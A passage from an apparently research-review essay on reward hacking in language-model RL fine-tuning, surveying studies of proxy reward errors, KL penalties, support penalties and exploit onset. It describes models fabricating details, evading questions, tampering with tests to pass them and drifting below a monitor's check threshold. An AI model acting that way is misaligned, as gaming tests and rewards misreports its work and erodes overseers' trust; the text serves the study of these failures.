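If the reward model instead underrates the output by 0.5, the output's probability falls, so the policy samples it less often and each further fall is slower. After 2,000 units, the probability has fallen only from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent.

Now suppose the policy produces one overrated and one underrated kind of output, each 0.1 per cent of the time, and the reward model's average error on these unfamiliar outputs is zero. After 1,500 units, the overrated kind is at 0.4 per cent and the underrated kind at 0.057 per cent. The average error on the unfamiliar outputs that the policy produces has therefore risen to 0.375, although the reward model has not changed. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) makes the same argument about choosing treatments with an estimated model, which is that the optimiser can exploit upward errors even when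 the average error is zero.

The loop also hides underestimates. A good reply that the reward model underrates becomes rarer, so anyone who checks samples from the policy is less likely to find it.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's gain came from such errors. They trained small proxy reward models on responses from three starting policies and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold reward. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 41 to 66 per cent of the rise in proxy reward had no matching rise in gold reward. In one run, this share grew from 7 per cent at step 50 to 39 per cent at the end. Gold reward levelled off but did not collapse.

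The errors depended on the proxy. A proxy built on Qwen3 overrated heavy formatting, and this error accounted for 35 per cent of the unsupported gain in a Qwen policy trained against it. Picking the best of up to 256 responses from the starting policy produced no such gain from formatting. This fits the idea that training exploits errors that selection alone doesn't reach, although the trained policy had probably also moved further from the starting policy.

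Policies trained against that proxy invented details about non-existent books, laws and companies in 97 to 100 per cent of test questions. A proxy built on Llama 3.2 gave higher scores to replies that avoided answering, and policies trained against it left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Before this training, the two starting policies invented details in 83 and 95 per cent of cases and left 10 and 21 per cent of factual questions unanswered. The policies therefore moved towards the reward models' errors, but neither behaviour was rare at the start.

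### Replies with a token missing from the labelled data

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar outputs. They used a model with 8 billion parameters as the gold reward to relabel 30,000 preference pairs. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters on these labels, and also trained each proxy to predict the next token in the labelled responses. A token is unsupported if the proxy gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less, and a response is unsupported if it contains any such token.

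The researchers paired each response sampled during PPO training with the starting model's response to the same prompt, then checked whether the proxy and gold rewards preferred the same one. In three runs, the two rewards agreed on 72 to 76 per cent of pairs with supported responses and on 58 to 62 per cent of pairs with unsupported ones. Chance agreement would be 50 per cent. The share of unsupported responses rose during training, which the researchers plot without giving percentages.

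Some of that rise may reflect longer replies, since replies under plain PPO grew almost to the length limit. If each token of ordinary text has a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsupported, a 200-token reply has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one unsupported token, and a 500-token reply has a 39 per cent chance. The gap in accuracy is also hard to attribute to unfamiliarity alone, because unsupported responses were more common late in training, when the policy had already moved towards responses that the proxy overrated.

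The definition can also miss strange replies. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the whole reply has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ but still counts as supported. The labelled replies came from UltraFeedback, which collects replies from many models, so an unsupported reply is unusual in that dataset but not necessarily for the starting policy.

The correction works through PPO's second network, which predicts the eventual reward from each partial reply. When a partial reply ends in an unsupported token, training sets the prediction target to −15, below any real reward. The token then gets a strongly negative advantage, even if the reward model would have scored the finished reply highly.

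In theory, the correction leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged once the policy avoids unsupported ones. Until then, it also lowers the values of some supported tokens. If a supported token normally leads to a reward of 5 but the policy follows it with an unsupported token 10 per cent of the time, its value falls to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3.

With this correction, gold reward kept rising for all three proxy sizes, while it eventually fell for most of the alternatives. The researchers also tested the method with a reward model trained on the original labels and GPT-4o as the judge. Plain PPO won 50.8 per cent of comparisons with the starting model after 79 steps and 46.8 per cent after 158, while the corrected method won 57.5 per cent and then 61.5 per cent.

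Under this method, the policy can't learn a better reply that needs an unsupported token. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the method improves the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. The guarantee doesn't cover anything missing from the labelled data, good or bad. The method also does nothing about errors on familiar replies. Thresholds from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ worked well, while 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ slowed improvement.

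### Refitting the reward model to the current policy

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) keeps the old labels but reweights them, because even unlimited labels on the first policy's outputs may not give the right reward model for a later policy.

For example, the best straight line for summaries of 20 to 40 words slopes upward with length, however many labels there are. If the policy has moved to summaries of 60 to 80 words, the best line slopes downward, because true quality falls from 0.96 to 0.64 over that range. Updates based on the old line keep making summaries longer when they should get shorter. The old fit is a statistically inconsistent estimate of the reward model that the current policy needs, and the policy gradient computed from it is generally inconsistent too.

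The argument depends on the reward model being too simple to represent the true reward. A model that could represent the curve exactly would learn the same curve from either policy's summaries if it had unlimited labels covering every length. Ackermann and colleagues assume that no reward model of practical size can represent human preferences exactly.

Their correction uses importance weighting. When retraining the reward model, they multiply the loss on each labelled pair by

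w = π(y⁺)π(y⁻) / (π₁(y⁺)π₁(y⁻))

where π₁ is the first policy and π the current one. Pairs that the current policy would be more likely to produce count for more. Averaged over all possible datasets, the weighted loss equals the loss on pairs from the current policy, so no new labels are needed in principle.

### An output with no labels to weight

The formula requires π₁ to give a positive probability to everything that π can produce. A softmax guarantees this, but a finite dataset can still lack outputs that π often produces. Ackermann and colleagues used 278,496 labelled pairs, or 556,992 responses. Suppose one kind of output has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under π₁ and 50 per cent under π. A dataset of this size would contain 0.00056 examples of it on average, so more than 99.9 per cent of such datasets would contain none. The weighted loss would then have no term for half of the policy's replies.

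The weights are still correct on average, because about one dataset in 1,800 contains an example. If we treat responses individually for simplicity, that example gets a weight of 500 million, while all the other responses in the dataset have a combined weight of about 278,000. A reward model trained on that dataset would be fitted almost entirely to a single label.

The same problem appears in the paper's error bound, which grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. With a largest weight of 500 million and 278,496 pairs, one term of the bound is about 2.6 million times the largest possible loss, at 95 per cent confidence. Importance weighting only changes how much each labelled output counts, so it cannot show how people would judge outputs they never labelled.

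### Results on summaries and chat

Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they also moved the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy, because the new reward model should be most accurate there. The table shows how often each method's replies beat the dataset's own replies, as judged by the gold reward. The corrected method had three rounds.

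| Task and starting model | PPO | DPO | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 43.7% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% (GRPO) | 70.3% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 69.5% |

The improvement on summaries is large and consistent. It also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the labels and judged the results, with a win rate of 70.4 per cent against 57.0 for PPO. The improvement on chat is about 3 points in single runs. Repeated runs on summaries varied by 2 to 3 points, so the chat results could be noise. Retraining added 19 per cent to the running time.

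The weights probably caused little of the improvement. Full weights would have made training too noisy, so Ackermann and colleagues capped the probability ratio at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. The largest weight was therefore 1.002, and a pair that had become 10⁴⁰ times less likely still had a weight of about 0.91, so the weighted loss must have been close to the unweighted loss.

Moving the KL penalty's reference seems to matter more. In a single-run comparison, PPO had a win rate of 59.6 per cent, PPO with a moved reference had 67.5 per cent, and the full method had 68.6 per cent after two rounds and 71.7 per cent after three. No version retrained the reward model with equal weights, so the contribution of the weights is unknown.

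The exponential tilt suggests another reason why retraining could help. If each of three rounds reached its tilt exactly, the final policy would be proportional to

π₁(y)·exp((r₁(y) + r₂(y) + r₃(y))/β)

which is a single tilt towards the average of the three reward models at a penalty strength of β/3. Errors that differ between the reward models would partly cancel, with or without weights. A weaker penalty alone did not match the method when Ackermann and colleagues tried several values of β for PPO.

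Their clearest evidence for weighting comes from a small artificial problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. With the full weights, three rounds of training came close to the best possible policy, while ordinary PPO stagnated. The starting policy covered the space well in that problem, but that coverage is missing for rare replies.

### What an average penalty allows

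Developers often rely on a KL penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. The KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a few outputs become far more likely. Raising an output's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻² makes it ten million times more likely but adds only 0.15 nats. Changing the policy's mix of two familiar phrasings from 10 and 90 per cent to 90 and 10 adds 1.76 nats, nearly twelve times as much, even though the reward model has learned from both.

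Limiting a policy's divergence from the reference model is therefore weak protection against outputs that the reference model almost never samples. Best-of-256 sampling has a divergence of at most about 4.5 nats and can raise the probability of an output from 10⁻⁹ to at most 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. But a trained policy with the same divergence could produce that output 24 per cent of the time.

A penalty with a fixed β is stricter, because training can subtract β times the log-ratio from each rollout's reward. For the output that has risen to 1 per cent, the penalty is 0.64 at β = 0.04, enough to cancel an overestimate of 0.5. At β = 0.005, the value in Wang and colleagues' main runs, it is only 0.08. A β large enough to cancel the reward model's worst errors also holds back rare outputs that deserve their high scores.

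In the runs by Wang and colleagues, gold reward fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations at β = 0.001 and by at most 0.007 at β = 0.01 and 0.05. They ran each setting only once. Dai and colleagues, however, found that the KL penalty preserved gains in gold reward only close to the starting policy, while their own method preserved them at larger distances.

The KL penalty also applies only to the text on which it is measured. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026), the divergence between the trained and starting models' responses stayed nearly flat during training, while the probabilities the model gave to the prompt text kept moving away from their starting values. This shows that a steady KL reading can coexist with continuing change in the shared weights, though it does not prove that any response became worse.

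### Good results far from the reference model

In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy should be free to move far from the reference model as long as its outputs stay coherent. They give the reference model the prompt and the policy's response and ask it to correct any faults with as few changes as possible. A supervised loss then trains the policy towards the corrected version. If the response needs no correction, the reference model is supposed to copy it, and the loss has little effect.

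When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained with the refiner on dialogue and on programming problems, reward and KL divergence rose together throughout training. With an ordinary KL penalty both levelled off, and with no constraint the policy eventually collapsed. The refiner also raised a small Qwen coding model's average score on four programming benchmarks from 25.2 to 33.0 per cent, compared with 29.3 per cent for a strong variant of GRPO. Training with the refiner took 48 per cent longer.

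The programming results are good evidence that distance from the reference model is not harmful in itself. Thorough unit tests score an unfamiliar program as reliably as a familiar one. The comparison of training curves probably makes the refiner look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers deliberately chose a learning rate at which PPO with the ordinary penalty began to collapse, and tuned that penalty only afterwards.

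The dialogue results don't show whether the refiner protects against reward-model errors. The rising score came from the same reward model that trained the policy, and it would also rise if the policy were exploiting an error. The refiner's filter could even preserve such an error, because training uses a correction only if the reward model scores it above the original. If a faulty reply has a true quality of 0.3 but a score of 0.8, and the corrected reply has a true quality and score of 0.6, the filter discards the correction.

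### New labels, disagreement and familiarity

New labels are the only remedy that adds information about outputs nobody had judged. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this by checking random rollouts against the gold reward during training. A checked rollout received its gold reward, minus a penalty if its proxy reward was too far above the gold reward. They varied how often they checked, adjusting the penalty to keep its expected size constant. Each tenfold increase in frequency raised the win rate by about 4 points, and rare checks with large penalties barely helped.

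One likely reason is that frequent checks find new errors sooner. If an overrated output appears in one rollout in a thousand, checking 2 per cent of rollouts finds it after about 50,000 rollouts on average, compared with 5,000 when 20 per cent are checked. But more frequent checks also replace more of the proxy reward with gold reward, so the benefit may not come from the fines. Checking 20 per cent of the 307,200 rollouts in a 600-step run would also take more than 61,000 trusted scores, which would be expensive if people had to provide them.

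Some methods try to update the reward model without new human labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) uses the current reward model to sort the policy's outputs into good and bad ones, discards the unclear cases and trains the reward model on the rest. The reward model therefore keeps training on what the policy produces, but it would treat any output it confidently overrates as a good example. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that generates its own labels by favouring the most common meaning among ten replies. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it won 57.1 per cent of comparisons, less than PPO's 62.9, and its results varied widely between runs.

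Estimating uncertainty takes fewer resources, and a common way to do it is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. If four models each overrate an unfamiliar output half of the time, all four overrate it one time in 16 when their errors are independent, but half of the time when they extend the same patterns in the same way. Dai and colleagues trained four reward models from the same base model and the same data. In the GPT-4o test, the policy trained on their lowest score won 53.2 per cent of comparisons after 79 steps and 51.8 per cent after 158, which was better than plain PPO but worse than the support penalty.

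Disagreement between reward models does not always indicate unfamiliar responses either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained by DPO with different values of β. A higher β gave responses closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, yet the reward models disagreed more about them. Wang and colleagues used disagreement to choose which rollouts to check, but each targeted check was no more effective than a random one. They also found a small excess of rollouts just below the disagreement threshold for a check, an early sign that a policy can learn to avoid a predictable rule.

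A support penalty works without trusted scores during training, but it penalises outputs simply for being unfamiliar. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports failures both with and without a reward for familiar outputs. The models had to answer requests under constraints that a program could check, such as using exactly five numbers. Training on the program's score alone raised the share of satisfied constraints from 27.0 to 44.9 per cent, but the quality of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. With an added reward for replies that the reference model found likely, the policy learned to repeat predictable phrases.

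Their solution gives a bonus only to replies whose average token log-probability falls within a range. The lower limit comes from the reference model's reply to the request with the constraints, and the upper limit from its reply without them. This kept quality at 4.6 and raised the share of satisfied constraints to 34.6 per cent, but avoiding unfamiliar replies lost more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction.

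### Reward error against reference probability

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of how a learned reward model's error changes with an output's probability under the reference model. In one of the two nearest studies, Yoon and colleagues found that answer quality and the reference model's average log-probability fell together, but their reward came from a program rather than a learned model. In the other, Dai and colleagues compared errors on supported and unsupported replies, but they used only those two categories and defined support by the labelled data rather than by the reference model's probabilities.

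*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a language model's estimate of the probability that a mathematical answer is correct as the reward. On 25,600 answers from changing policies, these estimates stayed fairly well calibrated, with half the error of a simpler way of reading the same model. But on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the average estimate was 0.28 and the true accuracy was 0.17. A learned reward can therefore remain useful as the policy changes and still be too high where success is rare. The result does not give the error on rare outputs, because wrong answers to these problems can be very common.

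Measuring directly how unusual a reply is would be difficult. Neither its total probability nor its average probability per token is a reliable guide, so researchers would need to group replies by kind. Finding even one example of a one-in-a-million kind would take about a million samples from the reference model on average. A policy trained against the reward model may produce examples with far fewer samples, but those samples are already skewed towards the kinds that the reward model overrates.

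## Exploits that are rare when training starts

An exploit is an output that earns a reward without doing the task the reward is meant to measure. Some exploits come from a learned reward model's errors on unfamiliar outputs, and others come from loopholes in a program that checks code. The policy may never sample a rare exploit during training, or a few successes may make it common, as happened with the correct programs for the factory puzzles.

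### One exploit in about 80 examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a model can pass the test without solving the problem. The model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, and it returns both its solution and the code that tests it. The training reward depends on whether the returned test passes. A separate program, not used in training, checks the answer against the original problem. An output that passes the test but fails this check is an exploit, which the model can produce by tampering with either the test or the problem.

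Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, directly on this reward. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the test. The other six got better at the arithmetic.

The researchers then gave those six models supervised training on 15,599 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, before the reward training. They had kept every solution that passed the test, so about 1.2 per cent, or nearly 190, were exploits. After this stage the models still produced almost no exploits, but several began exploiting the test within 100 steps of reward training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with exploits in 96.3 per cent of its outputs when it always chose the most likely token, and in 85.0 per cent when it sampled at a temperature of 1. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent.

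As with the factory puzzles, a success rate that looks like zero on a graph can still produce some successes. If each step used 32 prompts with eight rollouts each, an exploit with a one-in-a-thousand chance per rollout would appear about 26 times in the first 100 steps.

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three models with about 3 billion parameters on supervised datasets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were exploits. Exploitation began earliest with the 10 and 20 per cent datasets. Llama-3.2-3B reached an exploitation rate of about 80 per cent with all three datasets. With the 5 per cent dataset, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 per cent and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40 per cent. Both reached 45 to 52 per cent with the other two datasets.

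The researchers conclude that the share of exploits matters, rather than their number. But comparing datasets of equal size can't separate the two, because a larger share also means a larger number. Llama-3.2-3B's results with different dataset sizes are better evidence. The model stayed below 20 per cent after training on nearly 190 exploits among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80 per cent after training on only 100 among 2,000. This comparison is also imperfect, because the larger dataset contained many more honest solutions to learn from.

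Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), planted exploits less directly. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on about 70,000 invented documents that described three ways to fool a set of programming tests. When the prompt didn't describe the exploits, the original models never used them, and the retrained models used them very rarely. Reward training then made the exploits common in both Olmo models, after the researchers enlarged the rollout groups and loosened the limit on each update. The two GPT-OSS models took up the exploits only when the prompt described them. A non-zero starting rate therefore doesn't guarantee that an exploit will become common within a given run.

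### How rare is "Tuesday"?

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that rarity delays an exploit but does not prevent it. In one experiment, Llama-3.2-1B wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8 per cent of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31 per cent and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 per cent and reached 47.7 per cent by step 100, when the run ended.

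These words were not very rare by the standards of the two-output calculation. The published starting rates match counts of 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 in 640 samples, so the figure for "Tuesday" probably comes from one story. A single hit in 640 is consistent with any rate from about 0.004 to 0.87 per cent. At the estimated rate, the run's 12,800 rollouts would include "Tuesday" about 20 times without any learning.

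Prime Intellect is right that a low rate alone does not make an exploit safe. But the experiment provides no evidence about an exploit with a probability of 10⁻⁹. At that starting rate, only about one in 78,000 such runs would sample the exploit even once. The claim that no level of rarity is safe holds for training of unlimited length, but real training runs are finite.

### Predicting when exploits become common

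When the model, prompts and training settings were held fixed, the word that started out more common usually took over sooner. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that this ordering can fail when those conditions vary. They recorded 325 runs in which Qwen3-0.6B or Qwen3-4B was trained on programming problems whose automatic tests contained a loophole. The runs used 33 recipes, each specifying the starting model, the prompts and their order, the number of rollouts per prompt and settings such as the learning rate.

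They measure onset by t₅₀, the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts are exploits, or the run's last step if it never reaches that level. One policy started with a higher exploit rate than another but took much longer to reach onset. Even with the same starting policy, onset varied with the training recipe and between repeated runs.

An exploit's advantage depends on the other rollouts in its group. If rewards are all-or-nothing and advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, the exploit's advantage is about 3.9 when it is the only rewarded output among 16, but about 0.9 when eight correct solutions also earn the reward. Exploits that start at the same rate can therefore grow much faster on hard problems than on easy ones.

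Putting easy prompts first made onset earlier than many other orders did, possibly because hard prompts then come late in training, when the policy has already found an exploit and few correct answers compete with it. Deng and colleagues offer this explanation but did not test it separately.

Using more rollouts per prompt also made onset earlier. An exploit with a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in any one rollout appears in 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 and 6.2 per cent of groups of 64. But the larger groups quadrupled the number of rollouts per step. In the text games, where the total number of attempts was fixed, very large groups made rare successes harder to learn from. The extra samples may therefore matter more than the group size.

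SimHack is a simulator that predicts onset without running the full training. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and any other output. At each step, it draws simulated rollouts from these probabilities, calculates their advantages and updates the probabilities for every prompt, including those not in the batch.

To pass effects between prompts, the simulator gives each prompt-behaviour pair a short "sender" vector U and a "receiver" vector V. It computes e, the average of the sender vectors for the sampled correct answers and exploits, weighted by their advantages. It then adds an amount proportional to ⟨V, e⟩ to each pair's logit, along with a term that scales changes from earlier steps. This resembles the gradient formula for unsampled outputs, with learned vectors in place of gradients. So rewarding an exploit on one prompt can make it more likely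 on a prompt where the policy has never sampled it.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on the larger one. The predictions were off by 11.3 per cent on average, and their rank correlation with the actual onsets was 0.85. Estimating onset from five real runs of each recipe gave an error of 23.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.67. Both methods had an error of exactly zero for one recipe, probably because its runs usually ended before onset and so were assigned the same final step. Excluding that recipe raises the simulator's average error to 12.9 per cent, still well below the error from five real runs.

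The researchers also used the simulator to choose four new prompt orders. In real training, onset came 96.6 per cent later on average with these than with four standard orders. This is evidence that the simulator's predictions can guide the choice of training recipe. The researchers did not compare the simulator with a version that left out effects between prompts, so the result does not show that those effects are necessary to explain onset.

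### Two judge biases that training did not exploit

The rewards in these experiments came from programs, whereas *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used language models as judges. One judge scored each reply against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Another added a bonus of 0.5 if the reply contained a planted feature, which was either particular words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise or a fixed format. The researchers tested each of the four features on instruction-following tasks and health questions.

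The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478 by the researchers' own measure. It did not exploit the bonus for a warm tone on instruction-following tasks or the bonus for a fixed format on health questions. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that it missed these two exploits because they were rare when training began, and that it would learn them with much longer training. They do not report how often the starting policy produced either feature.

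Their own results suggest other possible explanations. Across the six exploited settings, onset was generally later when the feature was less common in successful replies than in unsuccessful ones. A feature may therefore appear fairly often but still be exploited late because it accompanies poor answers. The fixed format may also be hard to produce. When asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66 per cent of attempts, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features.

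The simplest test of the rarity explanation would be to count, in the training logs, how many rollouts contained each feature and how many of those received the bonus. If a feature was rewarded several hundred times without becoming more common, that would be strong evidence against the explanation, while only a handful of rewarded examples, or none, would support it.

A more decisive test would raise the feature's starting probability through supervised training while keeping the judges, prompts and bonus unchanged. If rarity was the obstacle, the policy should begin to exploit the feature, and should do so sooner when the starting probability is higher. A control group should receive the same supervised training without the feature. Increasing the bonus alone would be less informative, since the policy learns nothing from a bonus on a feature it never samples.

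Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, ran a similar experiment with different exploits. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, and a language model judged whether each answer was correct. The exploits were 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer that such judges sometimes accept. Before training, 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses (about one in 9,200) were of these kinds. In three control runs without planted exploits, the policy did not learn to use any of them within 300 steps.

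The researchers then planted each kind of exploit at 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the supervised data. They calculated each kind's exposure by multiplying the policy's rate of producing it by the judge's rate of accepting it. They then multiplied exposure by the 256 rollouts in a step to get the expected number of rewarded exploits. For example, if the policy produces an exploit in 2 per cent of rollouts and the judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time, about three are rewarded per step.

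In 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, the policy learned to exploit at least one kind of answer. The first kind to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In the main experiments, no kind with an exposure below 1.92 per step took hold. The time to onset was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure, which fits the 1/p₀ wait in the two-output calculation.

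Each successful exploit received between 234 and 804 rewards before onset. Without planting, all 14 kinds of exploit together would have received at most 0.03 rewards per step, even if the judge had accepted every one. If that rate stayed constant, reaching 234 rewards would take about 8,000 steps. Rarity is therefore enough to explain the failures in the control runs.

Rarity does not explain every failure in the same study. On easy problems, no exploit took hold in any of the 12 runs, although some had exposures as high as 9.4. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller advantage an exploit receives when most answers in its group are correct. The two biases in the rubric experiment could have failed for a similar reason, so a count or a planted dose is still needed to determine the cause.

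### Sampled exploits or drifting ones

Reward fine-tuning can amplify an exploit only after the policy has sampled it and been rewarded. But updates on other outputs can make an exploit more likely before the policy has sampled any of its kind, through off-support drift.

Amplification is enough to explain most of these results. The supervised data had already taught the models in *Countdown-Code* to produce exploits occasionally. Almost all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's later exploits involved tampering with the test, as o4-mini had done in some of the training examples. The hidden words appeared in samples taken before training. In the rubric experiment, the researchers compared how often each exploited feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful replies over the first 60 steps. The policy was therefore producing all six features before the earliest onset of exploitation, at step 68.

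Runs without planted exploits are a better place to look for drift, and they show little sign of it. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the supervised data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's exploit rate stayed near zero throughout reward training. In another run by Lyu and colleagues without planting, the policy produced five of the meaningless answers in 76,800 rollouts, no more than its starting rate would predict. These runs lasted a few hundred steps or so, and they can't rule out a rise in the exploit rate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, which would have been too small to notice.

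There are clearer signs that exploitation spreads to outputs that training never scored. After training on the arithmetic task, Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that the reward training had not used. Among Qwen3-8B's solutions that passed the visible tests, exploits made up 3 per cent after supervised training and 17 per cent after reward training. These exploits worked differently from the ones that training had rewarded. A language model identified them, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators. The spread needs shared parameters, but it is not off-support drift, because sampling could already easily find exploits at a rate of 3 per cent.

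Rewarding the hidden word "Tuesday" also raised the share of stories containing "iron" by 20 percentage points, although the bonus did not depend on "iron". Stories with "Tuesday" may often have included "iron", in which case training reinforced both words. An unrewarded feature can become common this way without any drift in unsampled outputs.

EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* comes closer to showing drift, but with supervised training instead of rewards. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20b on 14 types of programming exploit and tested it on other types, with a hint in each prompt. At each of the first three checkpoints measured, four of the test types never appeared in 64 attempts at each of 62 problems, which puts their average rate below about 0.08 per cent. By the last checkpoint, their average rate was 44 per cent. Training on some exploits made others common without showing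 the model any examples of them. It is still unknown whether reward training does the same to exploits that the policy has never sampled.

### A record that could show drift

To detect drift, researchers would need to save checkpoints often, log every rollout and its reward, and estimate the total probability of each kind of exploit on a fixed set of prompts. They would also need to decide in advance which exploits count as the same kind, since an exploit that is new on one prompt may already have earned rewards on another.

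Suppose an exploit starts at a probability of 10⁻⁷ and training draws 256 rollouts per step. If that probability stays constant, the exploit has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being sampled in the first 200 steps. If the log shows that it was never sampled but its probability has risen to 10⁻³, updates on other outputs must have caused the rise. If the probability stays near 10⁻⁷ until the first success and climbs only afterwards, amplification is the better explanation.

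Once the policy has sampled the exploit, the exploit's probability can rise both from reward for the exploit itself and from updates on other outputs. A parallel run could separate these effects by discarding every rollout that contains the exploit before computing an update. Any remaining rise would come from updates on other outputs.

None of these reward-training experiments published such a record. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) did question a model about a fixed set of programs at each checkpoint as it trained with exploitable tests. They asked whether each program solved its task, whether the tests would accept it and why. Scores based on the answers rose before exploits became frequent and helped predict later exploitation. But these scores measure what the model can explain about an exploit, not how likely it is to produce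 one.

Estimating tiny probabilities by direct sampling takes a very large number of samples, so EleutherAI used importance sampling, which needs fewer. A copy of the model trained on exploits wrote the openings of reasoning passages, and the original model continued from them. EleutherAI weighted each resulting exploit in proportion to p/q, where p is the opening's probability under the original model and q is its probability under the copy.

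The estimates were poor when exploits were rare. At the first checkpoint, the measured rate was 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ and the estimate was 3.0 × 10⁻⁹, about 100,000 times too low. Most early exploits that the researchers examined followed reasoning that did not mention exploiting anything, so the copy's openings did not cover the reasoning that usually came before an exploit. For the four types that had not yet appeared, the estimate rose from 1.7 × 10⁻¹² to 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ and fell back to 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ over three checkpoints, so an apparent rise in these estimates could easily be noise.

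The trend over the early checkpoints separated exploit types that later became common from those that did not. This was an easy test, because most of the negative cases came from models that never trained on exploits. Even on this test, tracking the log-probabilities of a few written-out exploits did no better than chance, so a record of drift would need to cover many ways of producing each exploit.
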